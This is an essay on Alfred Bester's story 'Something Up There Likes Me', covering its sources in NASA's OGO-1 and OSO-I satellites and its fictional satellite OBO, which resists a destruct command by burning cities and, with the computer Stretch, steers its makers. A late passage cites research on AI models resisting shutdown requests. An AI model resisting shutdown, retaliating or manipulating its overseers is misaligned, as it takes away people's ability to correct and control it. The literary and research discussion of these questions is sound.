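# Alfred Bester's "Something Up There Likes Me" (1973), a story of a satellite that wakes and cannot be switched off

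## The story, its author and the anthology it was written for

"Something Up There Likes Me" is a comic science fiction story by the American writer Alfred Bester (1913–1987). It appeared in November 1973 in *Astounding: John W. Campbell Memorial Anthology*, a book of new stories that Harry Harrison edited for Random House in memory of the magazine editor John W. Campbell. In the story, a NASA research satellite becomes conscious in orbit, takes the man and woman who built it for its parents, and responds to attempts to destroy it by burning cities.

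The plot details here come from a published summary, not the story itself. Jake Madigan is an exobiologist, who studies possible life beyond Earth, and Florinda Pot, who pronounces her surname "Poe", is an engineer. Both work at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center in Maryland, preparing and launching the Orbiting Biological Observatory, a satellite carrying experiments from several research institutions. During the project's delays and failures, the two get over their dislike of each other and fall in love. Within a day of the launch, a boom on the satellite sticks. They free it with a jolt of power, and within a week the experimenters are receiving messages unrelated to their experiments. The satellite has acquired a mind and goes by the name OBO. It is also talking to other satellites, some of them Soviet, and the authorities at Goddard, worried about secrets, transmit the DESTRUCT command.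 OBO is unharmed, but a city burns. They send the command again and a second city burns. Madigan and Pot work out the connection and ask Stretch, a mainframe computer at Goddard that also narrates the story, where they can go to be safe. Stretch directs them to a small country town. By the time it telephones them there, it has become part of OBO's network. It tells them OBO is about to pass overhead and asks them to step outside and see their child. They go out and wave, without much enthusiasm, and wonder how long the orbit will take to decay.

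Bibliographers disagree about whether this is a short story or a novelette. Telltale Books' *Something Up There Likes Me* lists it as a short story, while the contents list in Emory University's *Astounding* lists it as a novelette. Page counts point fairly clearly to a novelette, though "story" will do for most purposes. According to FantLab's *Astounding*, Bester's piece fills 24 pages of the first edition, starting on page 49, with the next piece starting on page 73. The pieces in the book that Emory lists as short stories run to eighteen pages at most, and the novelettes start at twenty. The Hugo and Nebula awards put the boundary at 7,500 words, so Bester's piece probably has about 9,000.

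### Bester before 1973

Bester had twice entered and left science fiction before he wrote "Something Up There Likes Me". He began in 1939, when his first story won a $50 amateur contest in the magazine *Thrilling Wonder Stories*. After three years and about a dozen more stories, he left to write comic books and then radio serials. He returned part-time in 1950, as a relief from writing for television. During this second period he wrote the two novels that made his name. *The Demolished Man*, in which a businessman tries to get away with murder in a society with telepathic detectives, won the first Hugo Award for Best Novel in 1953. *The Stars My Destination* (1956) is a revenge story modeled on *The Count of Monte Cristo*, set in a future where nearly everyone can teleport.

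Then the magazine *Holiday* hired him, first as a contributor on television and the arts and eventually as a senior editor. Bester wrote in his 1974 memoir, *My Affair with Science Fiction*, that reality had become so colorful that he "no longer needed the therapy of science fiction". The assignments he remembered most fondly included the first flight of the Boeing 747, test-driving new cars in Detroit, interviewing Sophia Loren in Pisa, and covering the NASA centers.

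Bester's second return cannot have been as late as 1977, the date given in the Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Bester, Alfred*, which says that *Holiday* closed that year. In his memoir, in print by 1974, he already describes the magazine as dead and himself as back in his workshop with failing eyes. Science Fiction Awards Database's *Alfred Bester Chronology* lists new stories by him in 1972, 1973 and 1974, and the Encyclopedia itself says a new novel of his began as a magazine serial in November 1974. So "Something Up There Likes Me" belongs to the first couple of years of his comeback, when he was about to turn sixty and was not sure he could still do it. His friend Isaac Asimov had told him that they were both over the hill, and Bester hoped Asimov was wrong.

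### Campbell and the memorial volume

John W. Campbell (1910–1971) edited the magazine *Astounding Science Fiction*, which he later renamed *Analog*, for thirty-four years until his death. He wanted stories whose science and engineering would hold up for readers who knew some, now called hard science fiction, and he worked closely with his writers to get them. Bester had read the magazines since boyhood and remembered the earlier stories as pulp Westerns moved to other planets, with space pirates in place of cattle rustlers. In the memoir he credits Campbell with ending that, writing that he "rescued, elevated, gave meaning and importance to science fiction". Bester's only complaint was that Campbell had not come first.

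Harrison conceived the anthology as a kind of last issue of Campbell's magazine. He invited writers who had worked for Campbell, and he hoped their stories would recall *Astounding* and *Unknown*, the fantasy magazine Campbell ran alongside it around 1940, more than the later *Analog*. He admitted to the nostalgia and said everyone had wanted it that way. According to The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Harrison, Harry*, he defended Campbell all his life, though he often held social and political views opposite to Campbell's.

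Several contributors obliged by reviving a series. Clifford Simak wrote a last story for his *City* sequence, Asimov returned to his imaginary chemical thiotimoline, Hal Clement to the planet Mesklin, and Harrison to the setting of his *Deathworld* novels. In the early 1940s Bester had sold Campbell two notable stories for *Astounding*, "Adam and No Eve" and "The Push of a Finger", and the novella "Hell is Forever" for *Unknown*. These did not form a series he could continue, so he wrote something new.

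"Something Up There Likes Me" is only partly an *Astounding* story. Looking back at the magazines of 1950, Bester described *Astounding* as hard science, *The Magazine of Fantasy and Science Fiction* as witty and sophisticated, and *Galaxy* as leaning towards psychiatry. The stuck boom, solar panels and short-lived batteries are the sort of material Campbell liked. The bickering lovers, and the satellite that scolds them in bad spelling, are better suited to *Fantasy and Science Fiction*, which had printed most of Bester's stories of the 1950s. A child that disapproves of its parents' sex life would have suited *Galaxy*.

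That last element is a little strange in a book for Campbell, given what happened the one time Bester met him. Around 1950 Bester sent him "Oddy and Id", a story based on the Freudian idea that unconscious compulsions, not the conscious mind, govern a person. Campbell telephoned a week later to say that he liked it and wanted to discuss some changes. Bester imagined him as a cross between Bertrand Russell and Ernest Rutherford. He travelled out to New Jersey and found a very large, dour man in a cramped office in what looked like a printing plant.

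Campbell told Bester that Dianetics had finished Freud. Dianetics was a system of mental therapy devised by the science fiction writer L. Ron Hubbard, who later built Scientology on it. Campbell said Hubbard would win the Nobel Peace Prize for it because it would end war. He handed Bester the proofs of Hubbard's first article on the subject and had him read them on the spot. Bester soon got bored, but he looked at each sheet for a plausible time in case Campbell was watching. When Bester gave a tactful answer, Campbell diagnosed him as emotionally blocked.

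They went down to a crowded lunchroom, where Campbell stood over Bester and urged him to clear his mind and remember back to the womb. There, Campbell told him, he would find that his mother had tried to abort him with a button hook. Bester, shaking with laughter he dared not let out, said that the emotional wounds were too much to bear. Campbell had noticed the shaking and was satisfied. He wanted only to remove the Freudian terms from the story, because he believed Dianetics had made them obsolete. Bester thought the changes minor and agreed to them for the honor of appearing in *Astounding*, then went back to Manhattan and had three double gibsons.

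Bester wrote this account more than twenty years later, as a comic set piece, when Campbell was no longer alive to give his side. After years of writing radio dialogue, Bester surely improved the lines. But the substance fits the public record, since *Astounding* published Hubbard's article in May 1950 and Campbell championed Dianetics. The same memoir also praises Campbell, and Bester says in it that he had worshipped him from afar, so he was not telling the story to settle a score. He seems to have thought both that Campbell had made the field worth writing in and that Campbell was slightly cracked, and he thought the same of the sanity of most science fiction writers, including himself.

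Bester's contribution to the anthology looks a bit like a private joke. Campbell had removed the Freudian vocabulary from one of Bester's stories, and the story Bester wrote for Campbell's memorial anthology has a machine with a mother, a father and strong feelings about what they do together. No remark of Bester's confirms that he meant it as a joke. He had used Freudian ideas for decades, including throughout *The Demolished Man*, and may simply have written the kind of story he always wrote.

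### The book about a real satellite

The NASA side of the story has a more definite source, Bester's nonfiction book *The Life and Death of a Satellite*, which Little, Brown published in 1966. The bookseller's listing on Biblio gives its length as 239 pages and its subtitle as "A Biography of the Men and Machines at War with Space". The book is about OSO-I, the first Orbiting Solar Observatory, which NASA launched in 1962 to study the Sun from above the atmosphere. According to the Kirkus Reviews reviewer, Bester follows the project from its conception through the struggle for funds, construction and testing to the launch, focusing on Hogarth and Lindsay, the scientist-engineer team in charge. The reviewer praised him for turning the jargon of "harried performers" into ordinary language by using the narrative, dialogue and pace of his novels.

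"Something Up There Likes Me" shares a lot with the book. Bester changed one letter of OSO to get OBO. A scientist and an engineer run the project in both, though in the story the engineer is a woman and the two become lovers. Both include a long wait on the ground, with setbacks, before launch. The book must have taught Bester how such a project goes wrong from week to week and how tired people at a space center talk to each other.

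It would also have taught him how people on the ground deal with a satellite, which the plot depends on. A spacecraft in low orbit is within reach of any one ground station for only a few minutes at a time. Time, in *science to see the sun*, described the routine for the real OSO. The instruments recorded their readings on tape throughout each orbit. When the satellite came over a tracking station, the station sent up a signal, and the satellite played the tape backwards and radioed the data down. The rest of the time the controllers could only wait for the next pass. In the story the second DESTRUCT command also has to wait for the next pass, and a city burns in the meantime.

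The ending also has a precedent. The real OSO carried compressed nitrogen, and *Time* expected it to work as a solar observatory for about six months, until the gas ran out. Satellite engineers know from the start that they will lose what they build, and Bester had put "death" in the title of his book. Madigan and Pot, who wave at the sky and wonder about orbital decay, also expect to lose their satellite, but they have reason to look forward to it.

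No known statement of Bester's ties the story to the book, so all of this is inference from the two works, though a safe one. In the memoir, Bester describes himself as a magpie who believed that a writer's ideas "must come from without". He read about a dozen library books at a sitting, hoping for one usable idea from each, and copied what he found into a commonplace book that he was still using in the 1970s. Someone with those habits would not write a whole book about one satellite and then invent another from nothing. He may also have drawn on more than OSO-I, since the stuck boom more closely resembles the troubles of another NASA satellite, OGO-1.

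### The title

Readers in 1973 would have recognized the title as a twist on *Somebody Up There Likes Me*, the 1955 autobiography of the boxer Rocky Graziano. Graziano had gone from street crime, reform school and an army prison to the world middleweight championship, and he modestly credited God with looking out for him. Robert Wise made the book into a film in 1956, with Paul Newman as Graziano, and people came to use the phrase after a stroke of luck. Bester used the idiom in his own memoir, where he recalls stopping work on *The Demolished Man* to watch an eclipse. The sky clouded over, and he concludes that "somebody up there" disapproved of the break.

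Bester's title changes one word of the phrase "somebody up there likes me". With "something" in place of "somebody", the protector overhead is a piece of government hardware, and "up there" is a particular orbit whose passes the staff at Goddard can predict. The satellite, OBO, is attached to Madigan and Pot, whom it counts as its parents. It is less clear who "me" is. The word fits Madigan and Pot, but Stretch tells the story, and by the end he has better reason than anyone at Goddard to say that something up there likes him.

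## How the satellite acquires a mind and a will

OBO's awakening starts with the stuck boom, an arm meant to hold an experiment clear of the satellite's body. OBO fixes on the boom and turns in circles, so its solar panels face the Sun only part of the time and it runs short of power. Madigan and Pot calculate that at one moment they can bypass the batteries and give the satellite a high-voltage "swift kick". They do, the boom extends, and the stray messages begin within the week.

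Madigan and Pot take a while to realize that the satellite is composing the messages itself. It has named itself using the initials of its official title. It talks to Soviet spy satellites and tries to send Russian words in a code that has only the English alphabet. Its abilities keep growing.

The first half of this sequence is technically plausible, because something very like it had happened nine years earlier, but the second half is fantasy.

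### The real satellite with a stuck boom

NASA launched OGO-1, the first Orbiting Geophysical Observatory, on September 5, 1964. Goddard managed the project, and Ludwig (1963), its project scientist, described the design. The body was a box 1.7 meters long. Six booms, the longest about 6.5 meters, carried instruments that the body would have disturbed if they were closer. Magnetometers, for example, would have picked up the spacecraft's iron and electric currents. The booms were folded against the box for launch. In orbit, latches released them, springs in the hinges swung them out, and levers locked them in place. One face of the box was then supposed to point at the Earth while the solar panels, mounted on a shaft through the box, turned to follow the Sun.

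A satellite has to find the Earth before it can point at it. *Orbiting Geophysical Observatory Attitude Control Subsystem Design Survey* (McKenna and Schmeichel, 1968) describes the four infrared detectors, called horizon scanners, that OGO-1 used for this. In each one, a small mirror swept through 90 degrees until the detector registered a sharp jump in temperature, as it would at the boundary between the warm Earth and cold space. The mirror then moved back and forth across that edge about 18 times a second, and its average position gave the angle between the horizon and the satellite's vertical axis. If two scanners on opposite sides gave the same angle, the satellite was level. If the angles differed, a motor changed the speed of a heavy wheel inside the satellite, which turned the satellite the other way. Jets of argon gas took over when the wheel could go no faster.

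The scanners could not distinguish the Earth from any other object with a warm edge. In laboratory tests, they locked on to the edges and corners of the room. One locked on to the artificial Sun, and the engineers fixed this with a piece of masking tape.

In orbit, OGO-1 was supposed to find the Sun, turn slowly about the line to it, and switch to pointing at the Earth once at least three scanners had locked on. It found the Sun without trouble, but two booms had failed to open properly, and one of them was in front of the scanners. Three scanners locked on to the boom instead of the Earth. Their signal was almost continuous, although the Earth should have passed in and out of view as the satellite turned. The control system switched to its Earth-pointing mode, but almost at once fewer than three scanners were locked on, so it shut off its wheels and jets, waited for a timer to run out, and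 started over. During the second attempt, the controllers lost live data for about eighteen minutes, during which the satellite used up nearly all its gas.

OGO-1 ended up spinning five times a minute, according to HEASARC's *OGO series*, a page from a NASA astronomy archive. That was sixty times as fast as the slow search turn in its design. The solar panels could no longer follow the Sun, and people at NASA expected the batteries to run down and the signals to stop. *Surgery For A Sick Satellite*, an October 1965 report in the New Zealand newspaper the *Press*, describes how controllers radioed commands to turn the panels to a better angle, though they never freed the boom. They did this eleven times in the first year as the Sun's position changed with the seasons, and each adjustment took more than 400 commands within three hours. After that, the satellite worked only in spring and fall,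 but it kept working until November 1969.

Bester's version has the same chain of causes: a boom that does not open, a satellite that fixes on it, rotation, lost sunlight and a shortage of power. So many details are unlikely to match by chance. The name OBO is also as close to OGO as it is to OSO, the satellite in Bester's book. According to Jad Smith's *Alfred Bester* (2016), Bester used his research for that book in the story. Bester's book came out in 1966, so he was probably doing the research while Goddard was trying to keep OGO-1 working, and he could hardly have avoided hearing about it. The link is still an inference, though a good one, because Smith's remark does not mention OGO-1 and no other known source says that Bester used the case.

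The kick of extra voltage that Madigan and Pot give OBO has no precedent in the OGO-1 affair. The real controllers dealt with their power shortage through patience and arithmetic, and had sent the satellite almost 20,000 commands by the time of the *Press* report. Madigan and Pot also do some arithmetic before they try the kick. Extra voltage would not have opened OGO-1's booms, which were driven by springs, but OBO's boom presumably has a motor.

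### What the kick explains

A malfunction, a conscious mind and a will with its own aims are different things, and the story gives different evidence for each. It moves from one to the next so quickly that each seems to follow from the one before.

A satellite can malfunction this way without a mind. "OBO is fixated on its boom" sounds like a description of an obsession, but OGO-1 did the same thing with a mirror, a heat detector and some switches. Its successor, OGO-2, launched in October 1965, had a similar fault. McKenna and Schmeichel report that its scanners sometimes locked on to the edges of cold clouds. In one episode, a scanner followed a false horizon for about seven minutes and pulled the satellite out of alignment. The jets fired for about 85 seconds in all, though the designers had allowed for one or two seconds per orbit. Repeated episodes used up the gas within ten days. An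 observer might have said that the satellite wanted something and was ruining itself to get it.

The engineers wrote about their satellites almost as if they had minds. McKenna and Schmeichel write that a "false earth" had "fooled" the scanner on OGO-1, and they call the scanner that strayed on OGO-2 "delinquent". The *Press* headline describes OGO-1 as a patient in surgery, and the article counts the commands it has "obeyed". Nobody who wrote this way believed that the machine had a mind. People often talk like this about equipment they have worked with for years. Bester, who had spent time among the engineers, made such talk literally true in his story, where the satellite has a mind and is delinquent.

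The signs of a mind all come after the kick and get progressively stronger. The stray messages are weak evidence, since a damaged transmitter can also send nonsense. The name is better evidence, because OBO has to distinguish itself from everything else to name itself. The best evidence is its message telling Madigan and Pot that it considers them its parents. To send that, OBO has to know that certain people made it, tell those two apart from everyone else who signals to it, and have some idea of what parents are. It also says that it is ashamed of them. The plot treats this shame as real and, reasonably for a comedy, doesn't address the objection that a machine could report shame without feeling it.

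OBO shows that it has a will when it starts doing things nobody asked for. Consciousness alone would not give it one, since a conscious satellite could happily carry on with the biology experiments. OBO sends its own messages over a link that the experimenters need for data, looks for company among the other satellites, and increases its powers. It does all this before the authorities at Goddard send the DESTRUCT command, so its aims cannot have come from being attacked, and the attack only shows how far it will go.

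In the plot, the kick is the likely cause of OBO's intelligence, but the only evidence is that the odd messages began within a week of it. This is a very weak physical explanation. Too much voltage burns out components. It does not add memory or connect separate circuits, and it carries no information, so it could not have given OBO the idea of a parent or a reason to talk to a Soviet satellite. At most, the kick might have switched on something already there, and nothing in the plot suggests what that was.

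Stretch complicates the idea that a power surge gave OBO its mind. Stretch is a mainframe in a building in Maryland, and it receives no such surge, yet by the end it belongs to OBO's network, makes telephone calls on its own initiative and tells the story. If Stretch has a mind, then a machine in this world doesn't need a surge to get one. Stretch perhaps got its mind through contact with OBO, or perhaps in some way of its own. Whether a surge is sufficient can't be determined from one case.

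The kick makes more sense as a way of marking the moment OBO comes to life. Popular versions of *Frankenstein* had long taught audiences that electricity brings dead matter to life, so readers would accept this without asking for a mechanism. The kick also resembles the slap that doctors in old films give a newborn to start it breathing, and the two people who deliver the kick are the ones OBO will call its parents. Bester may not have had the slap in mind, but it suits the story better than a technical explanation would.

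### Two earlier awakenings

Two well-known stories of the 1960s had tried harder to explain how a machine could wake up by accident. In Arthur C. Clarke's "Dial F for Frankenstein", a new satellite link joins the world's telephone systems into one, and soon afterwards every telephone on Earth rings at the same moment. A group of British telephone engineers work out why. Telephone exchanges are made of switches, which act somewhat like the nerve cells in a brain, and the combined network now has enough of them to think. In Robert Heinlein's novel *The Moon Is a Harsh Mistress* (1966), the authorities who run a penal colony on the Moon keep adding hardware to their main computer so it can take on more jobs. Eventually it has more connections than a human brain has neurons, and it wakes up. Mannie, the technician who discovers this and names the computer Mike, declines to argue about whether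 a machine can be alive.

Both writers assume that a mind will appear when enough switches are put together. They are guessing, but they are right to look for the cause in how the machine is built. Their guess also gives a reason why the mind appears in this machine and at this time.

OBO is a poor candidate for an awakening of that kind. The real OGO-1 weighed about 470 kilograms with its experiments, and its designers chose simple on-off controls for reliability. A jolt doesn't plausibly explain how a machine like that could wake up. OBO does build something like Clarke's network by linking up with other satellites, and it becomes more capable as a result. But it already has a mind by then, so the network doesn't produce the mind as it does in Clarke. Bester could have explained the awakening better by reversing the order, but he would have lost the kick and the parents that come with it.

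### The child and its morals

Clarke's engineers suppose that the new mind will behave like a baby, but it never speaks, and they can only infer its moods from the damage it does. Mike is more like a clever, lonely boy. His first project is to understand jokes, and he tries one out by issuing a janitor a paycheck for an absurd sum. Like Clarke's network, OBO is newly born, and like Mike, it is fond of particular people.

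Family terms for satellites were not entirely new at Goddard. Ludwig writes that the OGO design allowed the main satellite to carry up a small extra one and release it in orbit for what he calls "mother-daughter experiments". The phrase was ordinary engineering shorthand, but OBO applies the same kind of language in earnest to the people on the ground.

Madigan and Pot are lovers but not married to each other. OBO finds this shameful and calls their relationship "illikit". It presumably picked up this opinion by listening to radio traffic or the other satellites, though Bester does not say which. Nobody built the opinion in, since the institutions gave OBO their biological experiments and Goddard gave it commands. Nor did it learn the rule from its parents' example, since they are breaking it.

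The spelling "illikit" is a small clue to how OBO learned the word. A child who had only heard "illicit" would write it with an *s*. Someone who writes "illikit" has to have seen the word and taken the *c* for a hard one. That would suit a machine that receives its English as coded text and never hears it spoken. Bester may just have thought the word looked funny with a *k*. Either way, the misspelling makes OBO seem like a child using a grown-up word that it has found somewhere and has not fully mastered.

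The opinion seems to come from the same source as the word. OBO has adopted a conventional rule of respectability whole, as children do with rules they hear adults repeat, rather than reasoning its way to a view about sex. It applies the rule more strictly than most adults would. It has no body and no stake in the matter, except that many people in 1973 considered a child of unmarried parents illegitimate, and it may be embarrassed for itself.

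More worryingly, OBO cares about only two people and seems to have absorbed human morality without any sense of which parts matter most. It is upset by an affair between two colleagues, yet it burns a city when somebody tries to destroy it. Any source that could have taught it to disapprove of unmarried couples could also have taught it that killing people is wrong, a rule human beings repeat at least as often.

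This makes OBO harder to reason with than a machine that had no values. OBO plainly cares about Madigan and Pot, but they cannot rely on its affection to protect anyone else. They are against destroying OBO until the message about their love life arrives, so OBO loses its only two supporters with its first declaration as a son or daughter. Bester was writing a farce, and he probably chose prudishness because a prudish satellite is funny. The joke still depends on the idea, which also holds outside the farce, that a mind nobody designed would get its values from whatever happened to be around.

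### Stretch as narrator

Heinlein has Mannie, a human friend of the computer Mike, tell Mike's story. Bester instead makes a computer the narrator, and it treats human beings as odd creatures whose habits need describing. The name Stretch would have sounded right to anyone who followed computing, because IBM had built a real supercomputer called Stretch at the start of the 1960s.

Unlike most stories, this one offers a possible explanation of how its narrator, Stretch, knows what two lovers said in private. Stretch works at Goddard, where Madigan and Pot consult it, and later joins a network with access to the world's telephones and electrical systems. But by the time it tells the story, it is on OBO's side, and the reader has only its word for how the humans behaved and how reasonable OBO was.

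The telephone call near the end confirms that the narrator is Stretch, the computer on the line, though readers may realize this earlier, depending on how freely Stretch gives itself away. Readers who realize it early know that Goddard has at least one thinking machine before anyone notices OBO, and much of the comedy comes from clever people looking for a mind in orbit while one in the next room describes their search. For readers who find out late, the call changes the meaning of the earlier scenes in which Madigan and Pot consult Stretch as they would a reference book, because they were confiding in one of the characters.

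Stretch belongs to OBO's network when it telephones the town, but the story does not establish whether it already did when it recommended the town. It may have given honest advice as Goddard's computer and joined OBO afterwards. Or OBO may have been looking after its parents all along and used Stretch to get them out of the way. Madigan and Pot cannot find out, because they could ask only Stretch.

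## Coercion and human helplessness in the story

The conflict starts because OBO has been talking to Soviet spy satellites without approval, and the authorities at Goddard fear it might be giving away secrets. They don't seem to consider that OBO could also learn Soviet secrets, which would be very useful to the CIA. OBO carries biology experiments, so it has few secrets to give away unless it has picked up more on its own. The fear was also slightly out of date by 1973. The two governments had agreed in May 1972 to link an American and a Soviet spacecraft in orbit, and NASA engineers were already working out the details with their Soviet counterparts.

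The authorities send the DESTRUCT command as OBO passes over, but it has no effect on the satellite. All the electrical devices in a city then overload and the city burns, in what looks like an unrelated disaster. On the next pass Goddard sends the command again, and a second city burns.

Bester probably took the destruct command from rocketry. Rockets launched from Cape Kennedy carried explosives so that a safety officer could blow them up if they veered toward people. NASA's science satellites carried no such charges in orbit, and controllers retired them by switching off their instruments and transmitters. In the story, nobody at Goddard is reported to try a milder option first, such as shutting off OBO's transmitter or asking OBO to stop talking to the Soviets, even though it can read and write English and thinks of two of the staff as its parents.

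### Blackmail, retaliation and deterrence

OBO coerces people without blackmailing them, since the published plot contains neither a stated demand nor a threat of harm. OBO can write to Madigan and Pot, who could call off the attack on it, but it writes about who its parents are and how they ought to behave, and complains about their love life. It apparently never warns them that a city will burn if Goddard sends the command again, so they have to work out the rule from the fires.

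Retaliation, meaning harm done in answer to an attack, fits much better. Each fire follows a DESTRUCT command, and Madigan and Pot conclude that OBO is responsible. But two fires show only that the command leads to a fire, and OBO could be lashing out without much thought, as a small child does when hurt. OBO's own life seemed to begin with a jolt of extra voltage, and it does much the same to the cities, perhaps because that is the only thing it knows how to do to a machine.

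The retaliation is odd, though, because it hits people who have never heard of the command and never affects those who can send it. OBO must know where the command comes from, since it has been exchanging signals with Goddard since launch. But Goddard does not burn, and Stretch is still working there afterwards. OBO may be sparing the place because its parents work there.

Deterrence means preventing an act by making others expect harm if they do it, so they have to know about the harm beforehand. Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove* (1964) had made a famous joke of this. The Soviets build a machine that will destroy all life if anyone attacks them, but they put off announcing it until the following week, and an American bomber sets out before then. OBO makes the same mistake. Nobody could have expected the first fire, and it deterred nobody, since Goddard transmitted again afterward.

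After the second fire, Madigan and Pot know the harm another command would cause, but they aren't the ones sending the commands. They next look for help from a computer and leave town. No third command appears in the plot, so the fires may have deterred one, whether or not OBO intended that. If OBO had threatened Goddard before the first transmission, it would have been committing blackmail, but it might not have killed anyone.

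### A machine that states its terms

D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus* (1966) starts from a similar situation and involves real blackmail. The United States gives control of its nuclear missiles to a computer, Colossus, and seals it inside a mountain to protect it from enemies. Colossus soon detects a Soviet counterpart, Guardian, and asks for a line to it. The two machines exchange mathematics that starts out elementary and advances beyond what their makers can follow. Both governments, worried about secrets, cut the line. The computers demand it back and launch missiles when the governments refuse. The governments restore the line, and Colossus gives the orders from then on.

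Both stories share the worry about secrets and the contact between American and Soviet machines. Bester could have known the novel or its 1970 film adaptation, *Colossus: The Forbin Project*, but there is no evidence that he used either. The main difference is that Jones's characters know what Colossus wants and what it will do if they refuse. This makes their position humiliating, but they can save lives by giving in. Goddard could also save lives, just by leaving a satellite alone, but nobody there knows they have that option.

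The humans in *Colossus* are also helpless for a more sensible reason. Their engineers deliberately made the machine impossible to switch off, because a deterrent that an enemy can disable is useless. The people at Goddard built OBO thinking they could destroy it, and discovered that they couldn't when they tried.

Colossus and OBO take very different views of their makers' private lives, and a trick that works on Colossus would have gone badly with OBO. Colossus insists on watching its chief designer, Charles Forbin, around the clock, but allows him some unobserved time at night after he pretends that a colleague is his mistress and that they need privacy.

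Colossus's mission is to prevent war, and it can explain its worst acts as steps toward that. OBO has no mission that would call for burning a city, so its motive needs another explanation. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued that a system with almost any goal has a reason to avoid shutdown, because it can't pursue the goal once it is off. OBO fits this, since it wants company and greater powers before Goddard ever attacks it. But the argument only gives OBO a reason to survive the command, and OBO survives it without burning anything. The fires would help only by discouraging another attempt, and OBO leaves people to guess whether that is their purpose. In the newest published experiment on real machines, *ShutdownMod* (2026), Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues inserted requests to stop into 150 records of AI systems doing programming and other computer work.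 They tried six different requests at ten points in each record on seven AI models, 63,000 tests in all, and gave the models a way to check that a request really came from their operator. The models delayed, refused or carried on working in 0.8% and 3.6% of tests on two sets of benchmark tasks, and in 1.4% of tests on recorded sessions with software developers. The highest rate for any one model was 11.7%, for Qwen 3.8 27B on one of the benchmarks, and it rose to 47.5% in separate runs without the check. Some models said they wanted to finish the task, which is close to Omohundro's reasoning, but others instead doubted that the request was genuine. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) grants that some current models resist shutdown in some situations, but adds that most of the results for twelve models in an earlier experiment, by Schlatter and colleagues, could count as evidence against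 widespread resistance.

### Why nobody can stop it

The story doesn't need to spell out why the DESTRUCT command fails. Unlike pulling a plug out of a wall, sending a radio command requires the machine's cooperation. The satellite's receiver has to pick up the signal, its decoder has to recognize it, and one of its circuits has to act on it. Once OBO can control its own circuits, it can refuse to blow itself up.

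Sending the command a second time was reasonable, because when a satellite doesn't respond, the most likely explanation is that it didn't receive the command, and controllers normally try again. After one fire, they had nothing to connect a disaster in a city with a transmission from Maryland. The pattern appeared only with the second fire, so the humans had to lose two cities to learn the rule. A more cautious agency might have waited longer between attempts, but it would have had no reason to investigate the fire in the meantime.

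By then OBO and the other satellites can control every electrical system on Earth. Almost any way of fighting them would seem to need electricity. The transmitters, radars and computers at the tracking stations run on it, and so do the telephones people would use to organize resistance. In the 1960s the US Air Force had nuclear-armed rockets on a Pacific island for destroying satellites, but it could hardly have aimed and launched one without electrical equipment.

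Readers in 1973 had some reason to take this dependence seriously. On November 9, 1965, a single protective relay tripped at a power station in Ontario. Within minutes the failure spread through the grid and cut power to some 30 million people in Canada and the northeastern United States, including most of New York City, where Bester lived. In July 1962 the United States had exploded a nuclear bomb in space, 400 kilometers above the Pacific, and the pulse of radio energy put out a few hundred streetlights in Honolulu, about 1,400 kilometers away.

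OBO has no bomb, and a satellite's transmitter puts out only a few watts. To overload every appliance in a city, OBO would have to raise the voltage across the local grid and keep it high despite the fuses and circuit breakers. It could not do that by radio from orbit. The least implausible explanation is that it uses the telephone lines, since power companies were starting to operate substations by remote control and OBO's network can evidently make calls. Even then, the breakers should have protected most of the city. Bester worked out the boom and the solar panels with care, but he seems to have expected readers to accept the fires without a sound explanation.

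Madigan and Pot turn to Stretch because they need somebody cleverer than they are. Stretch tells them to find a safe place in a small country town. This is sensible advice for two frightened people, because OBO has burned only cities, but it does nothing to solve the problem, since everyone else still lives in the cities. It also takes the two people who have worked out the cause of the fires away from the place that might send the command again.

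Stretch may already have joined OBO's network when it gave this advice, and it has joined by the time it telephones. From then on, Madigan and Pot can't safely rely on anything it tells them unless OBO's interests match their own. Their interests do match on survival, because OBO wants its parents alive.

OBO could presumably burn the town too, since it has electricity and Stretch gets through to it by telephone. Madigan and Pot are safe there because OBO is fond of them. They might have been nearly as safe in a large city, provided OBO kept track of them.

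OBO's side is protecting Madigan and Pot, and quite possibly manipulating them too. Parents do both to small children. They decide where the child will live, keep it away from fires, and tell it as much as they think it needs to know. Although OBO is supposed to be the child, OBO and Stretch have begun to treat Madigan and Pot this way.

The story comes closest to blackmail when Stretch telephones OBO's parents and asks them to go outside and wave to their child as it passes overhead. The request is mild and nobody threatens them, but they know what happened to two cities, and they would be foolish to risk hurting OBO's feelings.

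Jerome Bixby turned a similar situation into horror in "It's a *Good* Life" (1953), in which a three-year-old boy can do anything he imagines, and the adults of his village keep smiling and telling him that everything he does is good. Madigan and Pot have it much easier because they don't have to pretend to be happy, and they can wave at the satellite while still hoping it will fall out of the sky.

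### Waiting for the orbit to decay

Their hope has some basis in physics. A few hundred kilometers up, there is still enough air to slow a satellite slightly. As the satellite loses energy, it sinks into thicker air, which takes energy from it faster, until it comes down and burns. At these heights the air gets very roughly five times thinner with every extra 100 kilometers, so a slightly higher satellite lasts much longer.

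OGO-1, the real satellite with the stuck boom, stayed in orbit for nearly 56 years. Zimmerman, in *NASA’s first Orbiting Geophysical Observatory to burn up in atmosphere*, described the satellite, the first of a series of six, as a test of new technology as well as an observatory, so even the attitude control failure that kept about half its instruments from gathering data was useful to later projects. NASA stopped using it in 1969, and it orbited as junk for the next half century. It burned up over the South Pacific on August 29, 2020, a week before the anniversary of its launch.

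It lasted so long because of its unusual orbit, a long, thin ellipse that took it more than a third of the way to the Moon and brought it near the Earth only once every two and a half days or so. The pull of the Moon and Sun also kept changing the shape of the orbit, and for most of those decades it held even the lowest point well above the atmosphere. Eventually that pull lowered the point again, and drag from the air brought the satellite down.

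A satellite in a low, round orbit circles Earth about fifteen times a day, always in thin air that gradually brings it down. OSO-I, the subject of Bester's earlier book, flew about 550 kilometers up and came down in 1981, after nineteen years. OGO-4, whose orbit dipped to about 400 kilometers, lasted only five. The plot doesn't give OBO's height, but a low orbit like OSO-I's would suit a story that depends on frequent passes over Goddard. Madigan and Pot might then wait from a few years to a couple of decades for OBO to come down.

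Even an honest computer couldn't give the characters a reliable date for the satellite's fall. When the Sun is active, it heats the upper atmosphere, which expands and slows satellites more. NASA launched the space station Skylab in the year the story appeared and expected it to stay up into the 1980s. The Sun was more active than forecast, and Skylab fell on Western Australia in 1979.

Orbital decay has an advantage over the DESTRUCT command because nobody has to send it, so OBO has nobody to retaliate against. OBO may not see it that way. Soviet photographic satellites of the period typically came down after a week or two, and if OBO was friendly with any of them, it has already lost several friends to re-entry and may be thinking about its own. The other satellites in the network might also outlast OBO, and orbital decay won't affect Stretch, which is in a building in Maryland.

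## How the story was reprinted and judged

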